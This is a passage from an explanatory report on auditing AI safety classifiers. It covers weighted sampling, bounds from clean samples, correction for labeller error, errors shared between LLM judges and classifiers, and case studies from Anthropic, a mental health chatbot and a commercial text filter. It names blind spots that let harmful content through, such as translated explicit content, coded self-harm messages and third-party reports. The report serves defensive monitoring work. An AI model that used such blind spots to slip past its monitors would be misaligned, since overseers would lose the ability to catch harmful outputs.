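The correction was just as large in a real evaluation. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested AI scanners that read records of AI agents taking tests and flag faults in the tests. Human reviewers checked a sample in which flagged records were heavily overrepresented. In that sample, 20 records had unclear instructions about answer format, and a scanner based on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, or 70%. After weighting,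 the estimated share of such records that the scanner flagged was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 51%. The interval is wide because it depends heavily on the six missed records, some of which represented many unchecked records.

The sampling probabilities can change during an audit. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates them after each batch of labels and weights each item using the probability that applied when it was drawn. An auditor who finds misses among translation requests can therefore shift more of the labelling to those requests, as long as someone records the probabilities.

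### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted sampling that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has used every day for more than a year. Pinterest measures prevalence as the share of views, not of items, that go to content breaking a given policy, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

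Each item that people viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection, and ε is a small positive number. In production both exponents are 1, so the weight is C × (s + ε). The probability p of choosing an item on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A language model then labels the sampled items. Dobi and colleagues give figures for three policy areas, where it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day.

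The risk scores affect which items the model labels, but they do not serve as labels. The estimate of prevalence, called the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, removes their influence:

prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Both sums are over the sampled items, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With the production settings, C / p is proportional to 1 / (s + ε). Per view, an item with a score of 0.9 is about nine times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.1, and its weight in the sums is about a ninth as large.

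The small number ε keeps every item eligible for selection. Without it, an item with a score of zero would never be selected, and no weight could make up for its absence. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) states the general condition that the sampling probability must be above zero wherever there are inputs. This matters especially in an audit for blind spots, where the harmful inputs have very low scores. Pinterest gives some new items that have no score yet a substitute, such as the day's median.

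With a tiny floor, the estimate is right on average, but the auditor has only one sample, and its estimate can be far off. Suppose the invented filter's scores average 0.05 over all messages and 0.001 over translation requests, and the auditor draws 10,000 messages in proportion to score with a negligible floor. Only about ten would be translation requests, with an expected 0.3 harmful ones. About three samples in four would contain no harmful translation requests. In the others, each harmful request would count as about 5,000, although the true total is 1,500. Raising the floor to 0.05 would bring in about 255 translation requests, including seven or eight harmful ones. Pinterest sets its floor below the lowest score it observes, which suits a measurement of overall prevalence. An auditor looking for blind spots needs a much higher floor or a minimum number of labels in each region.

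Very unequal weights also make an estimate less precise than the number of labels suggests. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σa)² / Σa²

where a is each sampled item's C / p. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, it is about 4, because a single label makes up half of the total.

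Dobi and colleagues simulated the trade-off on 300,000 artificial items, of which 0.5% were violations, with 10,000 labels per sample. Raising γ from 0 (ignoring the scores) to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the effective sample size was only about 1% of the labels and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. When they made the scores much less informative, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the interval widened by 63% because the sample contained fewer violations. The effective sample size barely reflected this loss of precision, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found.

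In production, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can check the method on the simulated data but not its results on the platform.

A single sample can also provide estimates for many segments, such as countries or parts of the app. Pinterest stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each segment and uses the same formula with those views:

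prevalence in segment g = Σ (C_g × Y / p) / Σ (C_g / p)

An auditor can treat the regions of a coverage map as segments. The auditor can also use the same weights to estimate recall in a region, by dividing the weighted total of harmful inputs that raised an alert by the weighted total of all harmful inputs there. The same sample can be reused when the regions change, so testing a finding under a different clustering takes little extra work. But a region with a small share of the sample will still have a wide interval, and may contain no harmful inputs.

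### What a clean sample rules out

In many regions, labellers will find nothing harmful in the sample. The usual formula for a confidence interval is useless then, because it gives a rate of zero with a margin of zero. A simple rule gives a sensible upper limit on the rate instead.

If a share p of a region is harmful, the chance that n random labels include no harmful input is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

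(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the auditor labels 100 inputs and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3%.

The rate of harm among translation requests is exactly at that limit. A random sample of 100 of them would contain no harmful message with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Labelling 300 would reduce that probability to about 1 in 10,000. For the 96,000 job applications that raised no alert, a clean sample of 100 would still be compatible with almost 2,900 harmful messages, nearly twice as many as the translation requests contain.

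The rule shows where labelling is a poor use of effort. In "everything else", the filter misses 100 harmful messages out of 650,000, about 0.015%. To bound the misses at that level, the auditor would need about 3 / 0.00015 = 20,000 labels with no miss among them. A sample of that size would contain three misses on average, so it would usually contain at least one. Those 100 messages are only 5% of the filter's misses, and most auditors would do better to label messages from other regions. An auditor who applies the rule to hundreds of regions should also expect some of the bounds to be wrong.

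The same reasoning gives an upper limit on recall. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automatic check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In 100 simulated conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the check flagged none of them. By the rule of three, its recall for defects of that kind is at most 3/23, or 13%. Similarly, if an auditor labelled 1,000 translation requests and found 30 harmful ones, none of which the filter had flagged, the filter's recall on harmful translation requests would be at most 10%.

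All these bounds assume that the labeller recognizes every harmful input. If the labeller catches only a share r of them, the bound rises to about 3 / (n × r). Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes 59 clean reviews if the reviewer catches every fault and 119 if the reviewer catches half. If r is close to zero in a region, clean labels there are uninformative, however many are collected.

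### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

People make mistakes when they label. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did in each of two policy areas. Language models also make mistakes, but Pinterest estimates that they cut the cost per label by about 95%, which makes far larger samples affordable. Even a low rate of labelling mistakes can badly distort a map because harmful inputs are so rare.

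Two numbers describe the labeller: its sensitivity, r, and its false positive rate, f, which are simply the labeller's own recall and false alarm rate. If the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence is

measured = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

This is the identity for the alert rate again, with the labeller in the place of the classifier. Rearranging it gives the true prevalence:

θ = (measured − f) / (r − f)

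*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The following table applies it to the invented filter, using a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. It assumes every message gets a label, so the differences come only from the labeller's mistakes. The last column gives the recall an auditor would calculate by treating the labels as true.

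| Region | True prevalence | Measured | Corrected | True recall | Recall from uncorrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and insults | 4.00% | 4.56% | 4.00% | 95% | 75% |
| Job applications | 0% | 1.00% | 0% | undefined | 4% |
| Translation requests | 3.00% | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 0.08% | 1.07% | 0.08% | 80% | 5% |

Before correction, the measured rate of harmful inputs is about 1% for both job applications and "everything else", though one contains nothing harmful and the other almost nothing. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the labeller's false positives. For translation requests, the measured rate is 3.67%, and the corrected rate is (0.0367 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.03, or 3%.

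The effect on recall is worse because most of the harmless messages that the labeller wrongly marks as harmful raised no alert, so they are counted as misses. On the uncorrected map, the filter appears to catch almost nothing in three regions, but only one of them is a real blind spot. To correct recall, the auditor applies the formula separately to the messages that raised an alert and those that did not, within each region.

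When harm is rare, the labeller's false positives distort the estimate more than its misses do. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, 0.1% of views violate a policy. If the labeller wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless views, about half of the violations it measured would be false. If it missed a tenth of the real violations, the estimate would fall by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to keep false positives low. It reports the uncorrected figure unless the estimated false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or the gap between the model's labels and people's labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect.

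The formula is exact only when the auditor knows r and f exactly and has labelled everything. A sample of 1,000 from "everything else" would give a corrected prevalence of about 0.08%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether the region contains any harm. In many such samples, the labeller would mark fewer than 1% of messages as harmful, making the corrected figure negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction with GPT-5.4 as the labeller, set negative results to zero.

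The auditor also has to estimate r and f by comparing the labeller's decisions with people's on a calibration set, which adds more uncertainty. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed positives to estimate sensitivity. If the labeller catches half of them, the margin of error is still about 10 percentage points. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within a fifth of its value requires about 9,500 harmless items, by the same calculation that Wei and colleagues use for prevalence. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives confidence intervals for the corrected estimate and a way of choosing the calibration set that narrows them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction, which divides by r − f, becomes unstable when this difference is small. At a sensitivity of 15% and a false positive rate of 5%, for instance,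 the division makes every error in the measured prevalence ten times as large.

In regions where harm is rare, it is often simpler to have a person check every input that the labeller marks as harmful. A sample of 1,000 from "everything else" would contain only about 11 such inputs, and about ten of them would be false positives. If the person judges them correctly, f becomes zero and the correction is just a division by r. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used the full correction to count mentions of pregnancy in Texas crash reports, where it made little difference because the labeller was almost perfect.

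### When the labeller and the classifier miss the same inputs

So far, the labeller has had the same error rates in every region. If it instead shares the filter's weakness and misses every harmful translation, r is 0 in that region. The labeller still marks as harmful 1% of the 97% of translations that are harmless, so the measured prevalence is 0.97%. That is lower than the 1.00% for job applications, which are harmless. An auditor who applies the correction with r = 90% gets a negative number and sets it to zero, so the map shows the worst region in the traffic as the cleanest.

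An overall check of the labeller might not reveal this. If the labeller catches 90% of harmful messages elsewhere and none of the translations, its overall sensitivity is 76.5%. That is mediocre but plausible, and it hides the problem just as the filter's overall recall of 80% did.

The two systems probably share weaknesses if both are language models or learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the truth, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. The same problem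 applies to harmful-or-harmless decisions, although the 60% figure doesn't carry over directly because two wrong answers to such a decision are always the same.

Evidence on confident errors is more relevant to blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two classifier-like models that grade text and return only probabilities. They took each model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers, and compared them with the verdicts of three general-purpose language models. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's errors and 86.5% of Decider's, compared with about 50% and 48% expected if the mistakes were independent. Using more expensive language models hardly changed the result for Jev.

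Some of these may not be errors. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so the human label may be doubtful. The seven sets also used graded scales, and the overlap was much weaker on a set of yes-or-no judgements about health advice. There, the language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%, which is still enough to bias an audit. None of the sets tested how well harmful content is detected, so the size of the effect in a safety audit is uncertain.

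Adding more models as labellers helps less than you might expect, because models can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

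The statistical correction doesn't work when the automatic check flags nothing. In the ordering chatbot's 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. With a measured rate of zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the values of r and f. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that a check that never fires provides no information about the true rate.

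Their system also had a blind spot in how it recorded problems. A language model scored each conversation on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. There was no category for such faults, and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The final check ignored the scores and reported a failure only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The evidence comes from a single company's product, but any labeller's instructions need a category for every kind of harm, and the auditor should read a sample of the labeller's written reasons as well as its verdicts.

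Human labels expose shared errors only if people read inputs that both systems passed. Many teams save money by sending people only the cases where the classifier and the labelling model disagree, so people never see a harmful translation that both systems miss. The human sample should therefore be a random part of the main sample and include unflagged inputs from every region. Pinterest draws its human checks from the same weighted design as its daily sample, so the estimated error rates reflect what users see. The rule of three gives a minimum sample size. If 3% of the translation requests that neither system flagged are harmful, labelling a hundred of them at random would find at least one harmful message about 95% of the time.

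The reviewers should not see the classifier's score or the labelling model's answer, since either could influence them. In Mohl and colleagues' final test, the reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have brought their labels closer to it. Zhang and colleagues removed all the automatic judgements before two people independently read 80 conversations. One person found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. They agreed on eight of the defective conversations and disagreed on another eight, and in seven of those disagreements one of them had missed a real defect. People can also share a model's weaknesses, most obviously when they can't read a message's language, so the auditor should give the translation requests to reviewers who can read both languages.

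## Comparing alerts with actual harm, region by region

The auditor can plot each region as a point on a chart, with its alert rate on the horizontal axis and its estimated rate of harm on the vertical axis. If the classifier works about equally well everywhere, the points lie close to a rising line. Regions far from that line are worth investigating.

### The four corners

The invented filter has one region in each corner of the chart.

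| Corner | Reading | Region | Alert rate | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | fires correctly | Threats and insults | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Bottom right | fires falsely | Job applications | 4.0% | 0% |
| Bottom left | silent and safe | Everything else | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Top left | silent and blind | Translation requests | 0% | 3.0% |

These readings depend on accurate labels. A labeller that often marks harmless inputs as harmful pushes safe regions up into the "blind" corner. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. They wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9%. An auditor using such labellers has to correct the rates for labelling errors before plotting them.

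A labeller that shares the classifier's weakness misses the same harm, which makes a blind spot look safe. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the automatic check on the ordering chatbot caught two of nine recurring problems. It did worst on problems that can be found only by comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. With such a check, a region of long conversations could easily look safe.

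A region may fall in the bottom right because its labels are too lenient. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier for chatbots, reports that a notable share of the classifier's false alarms were on prompts that arguably deserved a flag. The developers made this judgment about their own model, so an auditor should have someone else check such cases.

An operator may also deliberately accept false alarms in a region. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could have helped someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Everyday biology would have been in the bottom right of a coverage map from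 the first day, with false alarms that the company knew about.

### Distance from the trend

The identity for the alert rate, rearranged, gives the line that the points should follow:

alert rate = false alarm rate + (recall − false alarm rate) × prevalence

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) uses this relation between alert rate and prevalence for medical tests. If recall and the false alarm rate were the same in every region, the alert rate would equal the false alarm rate where there was no harm and rise in a straight line with prevalence. A region off that line must have a different recall, a different false alarm rate, or both.

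The invented filter has an overall recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.56%, so the line predicts an alert rate of 3.7% for threats and insults, fairly close to the actual 4.3%. For job applications it predicts 0.56%, but the actual rate is seven times as high. For translation requests it predicts 2.9%, but the filter never fires. Job applications have nearly the same alert rate as threats and insults but lie much farther from the line.

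The regions that fit the line worst also distort it. The line predicts 0.62% for "everything else", where the actual rate is 0.14%, because false alarms on job applications raise the overall false alarm rate. Leaving out job applications and translation requests lowers the prediction to 0.25%. An auditor should fit the line, remove the regions furthest from it, and fit it again.

Being close to the line does not prove that a region is healthy, since misses and false alarms cancel out:

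alerts − harmful inputs = false alarms − misses

Among threats and insults, alerts outnumber harmful messages by 600 because the classifier raised 1,000 false alarms and missed 400 harmful messages. If a classifier missed all 3,000 harmful inputs in some region and raised 3,000 false alarms there, its alert rate would still match the rate of harm. The auditor would discover these errors only by checking each input's label against whether it raised an alert.

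Distance from the line also reveals false alarms much better than misses when harm is rare, for the same reason that a labeller's false positives matter more than its misses. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) demonstrates the effect with simulated disease tests. In a region where 0.1% of inputs are harmful, missing every harmful input lowers the alert rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 1% raises it by about 0.5 points. Blind spots in such regions barely show on the chart, so the auditor has to look for them among labelled inputs that raised no alert.

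### Which regions to investigate first

A large distance from the line matters little if the region contains twenty messages. To decide where to start, the auditor can estimate how many errors each region holds:

expected misses = inputs without an alert × share of them that are harmful

expected false alarms = alerts × share of them that are harmless

The invented filter has the most misses on translation requests (1,500), followed by threats and insults (400) and everything else (100). It has the most false alarms on job applications (4,000), followed by threats and insults (1,000) and everything else (500). If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the weighted errors total 15,000 for translation requests, 5,000 for threats and insults, and 4,000 for job applications.

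Threats and insults rank high on every list because most of the harm is there, even though the filter catches 95% of it. The filter's errors in that region are probably scattered and hard to fix together. Job applications are off the line, which suggests that their errors share a cause, so a repair there may well remove more errors for the same work. A reasonable approach is to rank regions by expected errors and, among those with similar totals, start with the ones furthest from the line.

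These totals are often very uncertain. If the auditor labels 100 translation requests and finds three harmful ones, the estimate is 1,500 misses, but the 95% interval runs from about 300 to 4,300. A region with no harmful inputs in its sample gets an estimate of zero, even if the auditor labeled only a few inputs there. The upper end of the interval is therefore a better guide than the estimate for choosing where to label next.

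Operators without labels sometimes compare two versions of a classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a system for screening what AI agents do, can run a new policy in the background and record where it disagrees with the active one. Its developers use the disagreements to pick examples for review but don't treat them as error rates, because the active policy may be wrong.

### Anthropic's comparison of its classifiers with Clio

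The best-known real map of this kind comes from Tamkin and colleagues, who used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They randomly sampled 500,000 conversations held on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 31 October and 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. The instructions defined a 1 as completely benign, such as a chat about favourite books, and a 5 as needing immediate review, such as an explicit threat of violence.

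For each of Clio's clusters, they then compared the average concern score with the share of conversations the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean all the clusters lay exactly on a rising line. Squaring it gives 0.50, so a straight line accounts for about half of the variation between clusters. The other half includes random noise, differences between what the two systems measure, and the classifiers' errors.

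The two systems agreed that "ethically unconstrained" role-play deserved flags and that legal discussions did not. To find false alarms, the researchers clustered flagged conversations and looked for low concern scores. They found several harmless subjects:

- Requests for help with résumés and job applications. These contain a lot of personal information, which also appears in the tracking and targeting of people that Anthropic prohibits.
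- Programming questions close to security or networking.
- Combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which list weapons, attacks and damage.

The problem with programming questions has persisted. In 2026, Anthropic said that a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Misses showed up as clusters with high concern scores and few flags. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. They were also inconsistent on two other clusters, flagging 60% of the conversations in "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content" and 31% in "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

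Neither percentage measures recall, because nobody reported how many of the conversations broke the policy. Requests for extreme sexual content nearly always break it, so recall on the novels was probably not far from 60%. "Sensitive themes" is a much vaguer description. If every conversation in that cluster broke the policy, the classifiers caught 31% of the violations, but if only 31% did, they may have caught them all. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged conversations would show roughly how many violations the classifiers missed.

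The study's main weakness is that it treats a model's score as the truth. To check the model, people scored 200 conversations by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the model's, which is good agreement about which conversations are worse than others. But half of the 200 had already set off Anthropic's safety tools, so the check included few of the harmful conversations that the classifiers had passed, which matter most here. The model may have missed some of these too, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models and classifiers often share confident errors.

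Concern also differs from policy violation. The instructions gave conversations about possible self-harm as an example of a 4, although a distressed user may have broken no rule. A translation of an erotic story breaks the policy but might receive a low concern score. Some clusters could therefore lie off the line even if both systems worked perfectly. A cluster with a mean score of 2 might contain only 2s, or one 5 for every three 1s, so the share of conversations scoring 4 or 5 would be easier to interpret than the mean.

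A single catastrophic request would not appear on the map, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove the absence of a harmful pattern either. Their published chart leaves out clusters with an average concern below 1.75, where many of the clearest false alarms would be. A missed flag does not mean a user got harmful help, because Claude may have refused or another classifier may have caught the request. The study does not measure how often the classifiers were wrong, but it is convincing as a way to find leads, several of which are specific enough to act on.

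### An audit of 20,000 mental health conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audits Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot itself can refer a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it flags a risk.

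The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists reviewed the conversations that the language model flagged but the classifier did not. They agreed 97% of the time, and a third psychologist settled disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
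|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's verdicts needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also fired | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

This design applies the four corners to individual conversations instead of regions. The clinicians focused on the top-left corner, where the judge flagged harm and the classifier did not, and found 80 misses. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them. The two months are not directly comparable because the researchers raised the judge's threshold in December, after September's false positives overloaded the clinicians. At the December threshold, the judge would have flagged 258 conversations in September.

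The counts allow a rough estimate of the classifier's recall. If all 456 conversations that both systems flagged involved a real risk, the classifier caught 456 of 536, or 85%, of the cases found this way. If only half did, it caught 74%. The clinicians did not review those 456 as part of this process, so the true figure is unknown.

Stamatis and colleagues focus on failures of the whole system, in which a person at risk got no crisis resources from either safeguard. They report three such failures among the 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%. Including the 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk lowers this rate. The chatbot also failed to provide crisis resources in 3.8% of the classifier's 80 confirmed misses.

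To check for risks the judge might have missed, clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's or the classifier's output. They found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100% (95% interval 54% to 100%). It had also flagged five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2% (98.1% to 99.7%). The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six cases, so the review found no failures of the whole system. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is 0.5% of all conversations.

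This upper limit is less strict than it sounds because only 1% of the conversations involved a risk. A failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations would mean failing half of the people who needed help. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The 77 successes among the classifier's 80 misses are stronger evidence, but only for cases that the judge can recognize.

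The audit also does not break down its results by region, so it cannot show whether the 80 misses were concentrated in one language, age group or way of speaking. One example suggests that such patterns exist. A user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how strong the urge was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered help.

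The audit included only users who agreed to share their data, and they may differ from those who declined. A kind of failure that occurs once in several thousand conversations would probably not appear among 600. The audit did not cover other risks, such as delusions or eating disorders. It also did not estimate the classifier's false alarm rate, because the main review skipped conversations the classifier flagged. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

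### A commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, took the opposite approach and had language models write inputs to fit the regions. The study tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. The 2,332 test cases cover six kinds of harm in English, Ukrainian and mixed forms such as Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian. About half are harmful, and most of the harmless ones are deliberately difficult, such as a real bank's warning about fraud. A case counted as flagged if the service recommended an action such as review or blocking.

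| Cases | Recall (95% interval) | False alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| English: payment fraud | 84.9% (77.4–90.2) | 0% (0–3.2) |
| English: recruiting money mules | 94.1% (88.3–97.1) | 1.7% (0.5–6.1) |
| English: social engineering | 92.5% (86.4–96.0) | 4.3% (1.8–9.6) |
| English: romance scams | 85.5% (78.0–90.7) | 0% (0–3.2) |
| English: gambling harm | 85.6% (78.1–90.8) | 0% (0–3.2) |
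| English: bullying | 89.1% (82.2–93.5) | 1.7% (0.5–6.1) |
| All English | 88.6% (86.1–90.7) | 1.3% (0.7–2.4) |
| Written in Ukrainian | 92.6% (87.8–95.6) | 4.3% (2.1–8.7) |
| Translated into Ukrainian | 94.1% (88.3–97.1) | 0.8% (0.1–4.6) |
| Surzhyk | 97.9% (89.1–99.6) | 0% (0–7.6) |

From this table, the service seems slightly weak on some frauds and prone to false alarms in Ukrainian. Dividing the same cases by type of message shows more clearly where the false alarms occur. The service wrongly flagged 10 of 171 "minimal-edit contrasts" (5.8%), which copy most of a harmful message but remove what makes it harmful, such as a request for money. The other 8 false alarms were among 624 other messages on the same topics (1.3%). The service flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages.

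All seven false alarms on text written in Ukrainian were on minimal-edit contrasts, of which there were only 36. The translated contrasts raised none, so the language is probably not the cause. Mislabeled contrasts may explain some of the alarms. In an early version, a separate model judged 38 of the 71 contrasts written by Google's Gemini to be still harmful. Tuzhykov had them rewritten, but some of the later contrasts may also have remained slightly harmful.

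Recall varied most by who was speaking. The service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators (93.4% to 96.4%) and 89.9% of those from current victims (85.6% to 93.0%), but only 63.6% of reports by third parties (54.1% to 72.1%). Third-party reports made up 9% of the harmful cases but 37% of the misses. A map by category and language would have spread these reports over every region. The study did not test the settings that the service offers for third-party reports, so the result applies to reports sent without them.

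For gambling, the service's scores separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. The fault was in how it used the scores, so a different threshold might fix this without retraining.

Predicting the number of errors on a real platform requires data from that platform as well as these rates, because Tuzhykov chose how much harm the test contained. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three English categories with false alarms. The other three had no false alarms, but the data cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 3.2%, at which only one flag in five would be correct.

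Recall may well be lower on real messages. The study included no text written by people, and it had one human annotator. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all of the test cases, and recall was 93.6% on Claude's and 89.5% on Gemini's. On 28 harmful cases written by a third model, Alibaba's Qwen, recall was 67.9% (49.3% to 82.1%). A company that the vendor had engaged to arrange the study also funded it, though the vendor could correct only factual errors in the paper.

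A written test also contains only the situations its author thought of. Anthropic had this problem with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of synthetic prompts, it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. In live use, it flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. The mistake became clear when another system summarized many of the flagged conversations together.

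## Algorithms that look for clusters of errors

The regions of a coverage map are chosen before anyone knows where the errors are, and the errors may not follow the regions' boundaries. In Tuzhykov's test of a commercial text filter, the missed third-party reports could be noticed as a group only because each test case had a speaker tag, and real traffic rarely has such tags. Slice discovery algorithms try to work without them. They take labelled inputs and the classifier's decisions on them, and form groups, called slices, in which the errors are concentrated.

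### The problem in formal terms

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define an error slice as a set S of inputs for which

average loss in S > average loss over all inputs + ε

and which is as coherent as possible. Loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an input. In the simplest version it is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, so the average loss is the error rate. The user chooses the margin ε. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a slightly different definition, which compares the slice with the inputs outside it, and they set the margin at 10 percentage points of accuracy in their experiments. In both versions the labelled inputs must be new to the classifier, because a modern model fits its training data so well that its few errors there reveal little.

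The inequality alone is too easy to satisfy. The hypothetical filter makes 7,500 errors on its million messages, and the set of all 7,500 has an error rate of 100%, but the auditor learns nothing from that set. The definition therefore also requires coherence, meaning that the members share something a person could recognize and name. There is no agreed formula for coherence, and the methods differ mostly in what they use instead.

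The choice of loss matters just as much when harm is rare. The filter is right on 97% of translation requests and 99.4% of everything else. That gap is far smaller than 10 points, so an algorithm that measured accuracy over all messages would not count translation requests as a slice. Among harmful messages, however, the filter misses every translation request and only 6% of the rest. A search for misses should therefore run only on harmful inputs, and a search for false alarms only on harmless ones.

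### Domino

Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino for images. The method has three steps. The first is to embed the inputs with a model that places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". For ordinary photographs, the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. For X-rays and recordings of brain activity, they trained their own models on doctors' reports. This step is easier for an auditor of a text filter, because an ordinary text model can embed both the inputs and the phrases that describe them.

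The second step is to cluster the inputs with a mixture model. A mixture model assumes that each input came from one of several clusters, and finds the clusters that make the observed data most probable. In Domino each cluster has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of reference labels, and a typical mix of classifier decisions. The quantity to maximize is

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

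where i runs over inputs and j over clusters, P(j) is the cluster's share of the data, zᵢ is the input's embedding, yᵢ its reference label and ŷᵢ the classifier's decision. Because labels and decisions enter the formula, the model tends to separate harmful translations that raised no alert from harmless translations that raised none, even though their embeddings are similar.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the mix of decisions differs most from the mix of labels. With two classes, this difference is twice the gap between a cluster's alert rate and its prevalence. If the clusters matched the four regions of the invented filter, job applications would score 0.08, translation requests 0.06, threats and insults 0.006, and everything else about 0.001, which is the right order for an audit. But the score has the same weakness as a chart of alert rate against harm: a cluster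 with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would score zero. Domino makes such clusters less likely by starting each cluster almost entirely from one of the four outcomes, such as misses.

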